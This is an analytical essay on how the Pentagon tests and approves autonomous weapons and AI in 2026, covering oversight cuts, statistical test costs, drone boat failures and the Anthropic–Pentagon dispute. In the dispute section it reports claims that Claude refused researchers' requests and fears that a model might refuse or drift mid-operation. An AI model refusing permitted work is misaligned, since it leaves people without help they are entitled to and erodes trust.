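Under a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance from November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The corrected version also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel, and drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with that deputy. The memo doesn't change the rules for using these weapons or authorise anyone to compromise public safety.

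Delaying a new defensive weapon can lead to deaths. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Suppose a base has a 1 in 100 chance each month of a similar attack that a new weapon would stop. Each month of waiting then leads to 0.03 deaths on average. Suppose the weapon might also mistake a passenger aircraft with 100 people on board for a threat. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 a month, the weapon would cause 0.01 deaths a month on average, and the base should field it now. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the average is 0.1 deaths a month, and the base should wait until engineers have reduced the risk. Only more testing can establish this chance, so an official who records the expected deaths from delay but guesses at those from error has an incomplete basis for the decision.

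The paperwork requirement encourages officials to approve. An official who refuses must justify the decision in writing and report it to the task force, but the press release mentions no similar report for an approval that turns out badly. Approving is easier because a refusal goes on record immediately, while an accident may never happen. Requiring written reasons is still useful, because officials have to name the missing evidence, which the developer can then collect. If officials often refused for the same reason, the Pentagon would know which test facility to expand.

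Reusing an earlier approval works well for a net gun or a jammer, which does much the same thing at every base. Safety officials are not allowed to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A recogniser that learned to tell drones from birds over a desert keeps the same configuration when the Army moves it to a base beside a busy airport. The officials involved decide whether the move counts as a material change, and they may not know that it creates a new risk until they test for it.

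Interim approvals resemble the staged deployment that Koopman and Wagner proposed for self-driving cars, which depends on quick feedback from use. Guards at a base inside the United States can get that feedback far more easily than troops on a front line, because they can usually go and inspect what they shot down.

### Who is left to check

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He also ended its contractor support, saying an internal review had found that the office did redundant work that the law didn't require. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so the tests continue. The office approves test plans and tells Congress when a service has tested its own weapon too leniently, and about 46 people now do that for more than 200 programmes.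 Under Directive 3000.09 the director also sets standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons and decides how much retesting a modified weapon needs.

The Pentagon's AI oversight is even thinner. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), the department has 378 reported uses of AI, and its Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in them through assessment, testing and monitoring. The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

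GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and software for surveillance and tactical decisions.

| Question about the project | Answers from the ten offices |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Did any requirements match the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
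| Will anyone monitor the outputs continuously after fielding? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Had the office set up an oversight body, or begun to? | 9 yes |

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which six offices had identified risks and four had found none. The four are arguably more worrying, because people working on a target-recognition project with no known risks probably haven't looked hard enough. Some of the projects were at an early stage, though, as the GAO official who directed the review pointed out. The three offices that didn't know about monitoring matter most for learned components, since conditions can change after testing and invalidate a good result.

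The ten projects GAO surveyed can't represent all 378. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, three out of ten would be compatible with anything from 7 to 65 percent of all projects, and GAO cautioned against generalising, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The survey also closed in August 2025, nearly five months before the January strategy, so it covers oversight only before the Pentagon sped up.

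The 30-day rule would strain even a fully staffed office. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to judge one answer from a new model. Judging 3,000 answers on one task, enough to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 if all are correct, would take 250 hours. If 50 of the 378 projects adopted a new model each month, the work would take 12,500 hours a month, or about 80 full-time reviewers. Automated scoring could take over much of this work for tasks with clear answers, but someone would still have to write the correct answers and keep them current.

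The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, but it had done neither by 22 October. In September, three Democratic senators wrote to the administration that it seemed to be putting adopting AI ahead of governing it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". GAO similarly argues that troops will adopt software faster if they have good reason to trust it.

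### Britain's rules

British rules on defence AI apply whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a November 2024 policy for all the armed services, covers a learned component from planning to retirement. Each major part of the Ministry of Defence appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer who answers for its use of AI, and teams refer projects with the most serious ethical risks to more senior leaders. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by those officers, describes an advisory panel with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society. A British version of the guided drone would come under these rules because it contains AI, whereas in the United States the drone avoids senior review because a person picks its target.

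The British services also assign responsibility for risk to life differently. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry condemned the aircraft's safety case, which had left many hazards unresolved, and called for clear personal responsibility. The services now name duty holders, commanders who are personally accountable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and who can stop an activity if the risk doesn't meet that standard.

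American rules give the acceptance decision to officials who buy weapons, while British rules give it to commanders who operate them. A commander sees how the equipment behaves and has less reason than a buyer to protect a delivery date, but may not know what to ask about a recogniser's test data. The British duty holder system grew out of accidents to the services' own aircraft, so it fits a drone that crashes on a training area much better than one that attacks the wrong lorry in a war.

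Britain and the United States both review the legality of new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Britain has ratified, obliges each member to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon's own directives require the American review, and also require one when the department modifies an autonomous weapon. The protocol leaves open whether a retrained recogniser counts as a new weapon. Reviewing every retrained version would mean a review each week, but without new reviews the military could end up relying on a legal opinion about software it no longer uses.

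## How assurance requirements shape what gets adopted

Approval rules make some uses of a learned component much easier to justify than others, and armed forces tend to adopt those uses first. An image recogniser that sorts photographs for an analyst needs far less evidence for approval than the same recogniser in a drone that picks its own targets, so it enters service years earlier.

### The order of adoption

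Learned components usually enter service where a mistake does little damage or can be reversed, or where a person is likely to catch it. Software that predicts which part of a lorry will wear out next does little harm when it is wrong, because a mechanic looks at the part before replacing it. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images may get lost, but it costs a few hundred dollars. The table shows how far other uses had progressed by late 2026.

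| Use | Main cost of a mistake | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting surveillance images | An analyst wastes time or misses an object | Routine use (Maven) |
| Flying a small drone's last 500 metres | A lost drone, or a strike on the wrong vehicle | Six Ukrainian makers passed a trial for procurement |
| Shooting down drones near a base | A hit on a friendly or civilian aircraft | Pentagon is speeding up approvals |
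| Choosing manoeuvres for an uncrewed wingman | A lost aircraft worth millions | Flight trials |
| Flying a fighter with people on board | A dead crew | Experiments with safety pilots |
| Controlling an airliner | Hundreds of deaths | European regulator won't yet accept it |

Civil aviation fits the pattern closely. The FAA's first worked example is a system that suggests a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore, and the joint standard that industry is drafting does not cover functions whose failure can kill people.

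The order of adoption partly reflects how hard each job is, since the Pentagon's drone boats still struggled to recognise ships. But learned agents were already flying mock dogfights in 2023, and no air force is known to have put one in charge of a crewed fighter in service. For that use, the ability came well before the evidence that would justify relying on it.

Some cases don't fit. Russia's V2U drone reportedly finds and attacks targets with no operator. If the Israeli officers' account is right, the army approved Lavender's target lists about two weeks into the war. Neither system's mistakes can be undone, but they mostly kill people outside the force that uses it. The order in which militaries adopt learned components therefore seems to depend more on how much a mistake harms them than on how much harm it does in total.

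Robotaxis are a different kind of exception. Waymo's cars carry the public every day, even though an error by a learned driver can kill passengers. Waymo could gather evidence on an unusual scale, and a car can usually stop when the system's confidence is low, whereas an airliner can't stop in mid-air and a missile flies only once.

### What evidence costs per weapon

Showing that a drone makes fewer than one false engagement per 1,000 launches takes about 3,000 launches without a false engagement, by the rule of three. If every launch destroys a $600 drone, the drones cost $1.8 million. The same test would cost $750 million with the sea drones Ukraine uses, which Reuters priced at close to $250,000 each in August 2025. The American equivalents cost up to a few million dollars each, and at $2 million each the test would cost $6 billion. These are upper limits because testers can often recover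 the vehicle, but to do so they must call off the run before impact, which leaves the last moments untested.

The size of the fleet matters as much as the price. Suppose an army buys *N* single-use weapons, wants to show a false engagement rate below *p*, and uses up one weapon per test. Then

test weapons / fleet = 3 / (*p* × *N*).

With a limit of 1 false engagement in 1,000, testing uses up 3 percent of a purchase of 100,000 drones, but it would take three times the whole purchase of 1,000 missiles. The share used up in testing falls as *p* × *N* rises. This product is the number of false engagements the fleet would make over its life if it were exactly at the limit, which is 100 for the drones and 1 for the missiles. Buyers of small, costly fleets therefore have to get their assurance elsewhere, for instance by restricting where the weapon may fly or by keeping an operator in charge.

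Cheap drones also keep producing data after the army buys them. A force that launches 10,000 a month reaches 3,000 launches in nine days, whereas the X-62A made 21 test flights. The data are mainly useful for measuring hit rates, because many false engagements go unseen.

### Fixed models and changing ones

Rules that tie evidence to one version of a model favour uses where the model can stay the same. A developer can freeze a network that plans an aircraft's climb to cruising altitude and test it once, because the best climb doesn't change when a competitor studies the software. A model that recognises enemy equipment at the front has to be retrained, and tested again, whenever the enemy changes its camouflage.

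Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at a think-tank event covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI updates may arrive within hours or days. The services used to upgrade command software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several rounds of testing. A model that doesn't get its updates goes stale and may become worse than having no AI, he said. He suggested training people in combat units to test updates on the spot.

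A tester in the unit could quickly discover that an update no longer finds lorries under nets, but could not measure a false engagement rate of 1 in 1,000 in an afternoon. The tester would also answer to a commander who wants the drones that evening. It would be reasonable for a central laboratory to maintain a large set of difficult scenes, including ambulances and buses, and for the unit's tester to run every update on these scenes.

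The Pentagon also buys large language models as a series of frozen versions, even though it wants new models within 30 days of release. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, describes how the Pentagon used Anthropic's model, Claude. A deployed version doesn't change. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so it trains a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving.

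### The advantage of being semi-autonomous

Directive 3000.09 exempts a weapon from senior review if an operator selects the target. A manufacturer whose drone could search for targets on its own therefore has good reason to sell it with a button for the operator to confirm the target. An article in Just Security gives several examples of weapons that can do more than armies use them to do. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target without a data link, but operators largely flew them by hand until the final dive. The article also warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

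A weapon's classification can be hard to settle even after it has been used in combat. A 2021 United Nations report described possible autonomous use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating forces in Libya. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

Labeling a weapon semi-autonomous can be legitimate rather than evasive, since an operator who really does choose the target prevents many mistakes. But the weapon's combat record is misleading if the force later uses it to justify removing the operator. Suppose the software locks on to the wrong object in 20 of 1,000 launches, and operators reject 18 of those locks. The record would show 2 false engagements per 1,000 launches, but the drone would make 20 if it flew alone. A force can avoid this error by logging every lock that an operator rejects, which takes almost no extra work.

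The rules may soon change. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Senator Joni Ernst that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. He cited adversaries' current capabilities and lessons from the war in Iran, and said the United States wanted machines that could look for mines autonomously in the Strait of Hormuz. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the defence secretary must notify Congress's defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and give reasons. Through 2029 he must also report to them every year on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

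### Whether testing slows adoption

Hegseth's January 2026 memo lists testing among the blockers to remove. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, argue that cutting corners on testing can slow adoption, because troops who receive a new tool with little evidence behind it may use it "gingerly or not at all". Both men have led the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation, so they know its record but are also defending their former employer.

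The F-35 fighter supports part of each side's case. Its testers needed a simulator for combat scenarios that were too expensive or dangerous to fly. The programme underestimated the work, abandoned its first attempt and started again. This delayed full-rate production, which could not begin until the second simulator was ready. But by then the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft under interim approvals. Testing therefore barely delayed deliveries to squadrons, and faults that surfaced late cost more to fix than they would have earlier.

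Much of the delay in buying weapons is unrelated to testing. Under Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of drones quickly, the Pentagon awarded some prototype contracts in 110 days instead of the usual 12 to 18 months. It saved that time by simplifying contracts, which did not require less testing.

People who favour more testing also object to testing that is poorly matched to the system. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security worries about the department "getting bogged down in process" by treating all AI alike. He said software for personnel records should face very different tests from a weapon. Wallin, Schmidt and Guertin all want operators to join the testing early. Schmidt and Guertin would also let developmental test results count towards operational testing, and would allow limited fielding of early versions if units could quickly return to the old software.

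The two camps share many proposals for going faster but differ over who should judge whether a system is ready. Schmidt and Guertin want that judgement made by an office outside the programme, with enough staff and the freedom to report bad news. By their account, Pentagon leaders argue that a smaller workforce forces testers to innovate. Schmidt and Guertin reply that automated tools for realistic testing are still close to prototypes, so cutting experienced testers now leaves a gap in testing.

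Schmidt and Guertin base their claim about trust on experience and examples, and they don't measure how quickly units adopt well-tested and poorly tested equipment. Some evidence fits their claim. Special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's early software because they found it useless, and troops elsewhere discovered in the field that a drone could not link with a Navy ship. But the artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept" without knowing why Maven had chosen each target shows that people also use systems they don't understand.

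Operators' distrust of a weapon protects people only if the operators can see its failures. If a drone loses its link on one flight in three, its operators know within a week and stop using it. If it strikes the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 launches, an operator who flies ten a week would see that happen about once in two years, even if every strike were visible. Troops are good judges of whether a weapon works, but they can't be expected to notice rare false engagements, so a weapon with a high hit rate will probably win their trust whatever its false engagement rate.

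Shanahan also argued that if the Pentagon fields AI as fast as possible for fear of losing to China, it will learn on the battlefield that some systems don't work as intended, while the adversary tries to counter them. But delay also gives an enemy time to prepare. His argument is strongest for weapons that opponents will study closely and weakest for software they never see.

### The failed trials of 2025

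In July 2025 the US Navy tested some of its leading autonomous drone boats off California. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its side and jumped over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

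The boats came from two competing companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents involved software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. A Pentagon spokesperson called the testing "competitive and iterative".

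After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. An L3Harris executive said the company stood behind the product's safety. The Navy office that bought the boats came under review after a series of setbacks, and officials considered closing it. Meanwhile, BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month under Navy commitments of at least $160 million, before there was enough evidence that they were safe.

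Anduril, a much larger start-up, also had failures that year. In May, more than a dozen Navy drone boats running its Lattice software automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). In November, two of its Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests. One fell from 2.4 kilometres and the other went into a spiral, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Reuters reported the crashes as part of a wider gap between the company's claims and the performance of some of its drones.

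Anduril called the reports part of a wave of critical coverage. It blamed a rotor fault for the crash of a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, during Army training in Germany that January, and said it had fixed the fault. According to DroneXL (2025), an Army officer told reporters that the aircraft still needed better power management in extreme cold.

These incidents are weak evidence about learned components. A rotor, a battery and a tow line can fail on any vehicle, and the communication failures occurred between pieces of software that might each have passed its own tests. The incidents better support Schmidt and Guertin's point that faults often appear where systems from different makers connect. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the reports omit the number of flights.

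Supporters of fast fielding could fairly say that these trials served their purpose. Nobody died, and the Navy learned with little harm done that its boats were not ready. A safeguard also worked in the May incident, when the boats stopped after something went wrong. But stopping is a safe fallback only when nothing is approaching, as the July collision showed, and a dozen motionless boats would be easy targets in a battle.

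Altius has a worse history because it had problems in Ukraine before the Air Force crashes. Anduril sent about 100 of the drones there in 2023. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 because Russian jamming often cut their communications and they failed to hit targets, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril says its drones struck a significant number of Russian targets. The SBU's decision supports the argument that units drop what doesn't work, but the evidence came from combat, and a few months of trials against realistic jamming might have produced it sooner.

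The failures did not stop Anduril's larger programmes, and its uncrewed wingman was flying in Air Force trials in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the best-known recent dispute about reliability, the supplier, Anthropic, wanted stricter limits than its customer, the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

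Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection to surveillance was mainly about civil liberties.

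Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, gave his side on a podcast, as the Associated Press reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He described a scenario in which a Chinese hypersonic missile left 90 seconds to respond. He argued that a human operator might not be able to tell what to aim at, and that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would take place in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that shot down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He said the military was developing procedures that matched the level of autonomy to the risk.

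Michael said Anthropic offered exceptions for such cases, but he found that unworkable because he couldn't predict every use for the next 20 years. Anthropic disputed parts of his account. His examples are good, since there are few bystanders in space and a base can control its own airspace. But they support autonomy only under particular conditions, and the Pentagon wanted a contract covering every lawful use. Anthropic wanted autonomous warfare forbidden by default until someone showed that a use was safe, while the Pentagon wanted it allowed unless a law forbade it.

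Michael also feared that the software might go down, or that "some refusal happened", in the middle of a fight, leaving troops at risk (Fortune, 2026). Until recently Claude had been the only model authorised for classified work, so there was no substitute. Developers of any recogniser have to trade failures to act, which worried Michael, against mistaken actions, which worried Amodei.

Testing could have informed both worries, that Claude would wrongly refuse military requests and that it would attack the wrong target. If Claude handled 3,000 realistic military requests without a wrongful refusal, the rule of three would put its rate of such refusals below about 1 in 1,000, and this test needs no aircraft or firing range. Measuring how often Claude would attack the wrong target is much harder because testers would need a weapon, sensors and realistic scenes with civilians in them. Neither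 Amodei's statement nor Michael's podcast remarks included an error rate, and the Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the Pentagon was using a frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which excluded it from certain defence work. Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael.

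Anthropic sued and got opposite results from two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the company's limits on military use existed only in the contract. The government's four-page risk memo warned of backdoors and of Claude's behaviour "drifting", but didn't explain why the Pentagon's own tests of each model would miss these problems.

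On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The district court's order says that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version. The majority held that a risk could justify exclusion even if the company had no bad intent, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

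On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The majority's reasoning gives the Pentagon considerable room to treat a supplier's safety limits as a defect. A supplier with doubts about an autonomous use can still refuse to sell, but if rivals accept the terms, its refusal may change which company's model the Pentagon adopts more than whether it adopts one.

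### What Project Agincourt's evidence can show

Hegseth launched Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. It is supposed to produce a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets a 7 January deadline for sending Trump a nominee to lead the command.

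The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale" and that no system would be declared ready on paper. MeriTalk reports that the letter doesn't give a start date for operational testing. The leaders' rule is better than buying from brochures, and it would have exposed the problems with Altius early. But competitions, exercises and combat each measure different things. The table uses invented launch counts for one type of drone and assumes that testers see no false engagements.

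| Evidence | Launches with a known result | Margin on a 60% hit rate | Upper bound on false engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 20 | ±21 points | 14% |
| Large exercise | 300 | ±6 points | 1% |
| A month of combat, 1 in 10 results seen | 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.3% |
| A month of combat, every result seen | 10,000 | ±1 point | 0.03% |

A competition has too few launches to reveal a dangerous drone. A drone that makes a false engagement on 1 launch in 100 has an 82 percent chance of completing 20 launches without one, compared with 98 percent for a drone ten times safer. The winning score also tends to overstate the winner's performance. If eight drones all hit 60 percent of the time and each gets 20 launches, the best score will average about 75 percent. The organisers should therefore test the winner again and use only the second result to predict its performance.

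Exercises can include enough launches to compare hit rates, but their upper bound on the false-engagement rate is valid only if they include civilian vehicles, decoys and jamming. West and Strasiser also want commanders in Europe and the Pacific to choose their own mixes of systems because conditions differ. That is sensible, but it makes results from one theatre weaker evidence for the other. Splitting a fixed number of launches equally between the two theatres doubles the upper bound on the false-engagement rate in each.

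The people who deploy the drones may also be the ones who test them. The National Law Review expects a joint task force for autonomous warfare to handle training, deployment and operational testing. A Senate bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests, though it was unclear whether the provision would survive negotiations with the House. Putting testers beside operators should speed up feedback, which Shanahan and Wallin both want, but it also removes some of the independence that Schmidt and Guertin consider essential. A command that Hegseth created to spread drones quickly would have to report any that were unsafe.

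Of the sources in the table, only combat can come close to measuring a rate of one false engagement in 1,000, and the mistakes have to happen before they can be counted. With 500 observed launches, commanders could tell a drone that makes one false engagement per 100 launches from one that makes one per 1,000, but by then the worse drone would have struck about five wrong targets. Project Agincourt could reduce that number by first using each new system where few civilians live, and by counting false engagements separately from hits when it decides which systems to cut.
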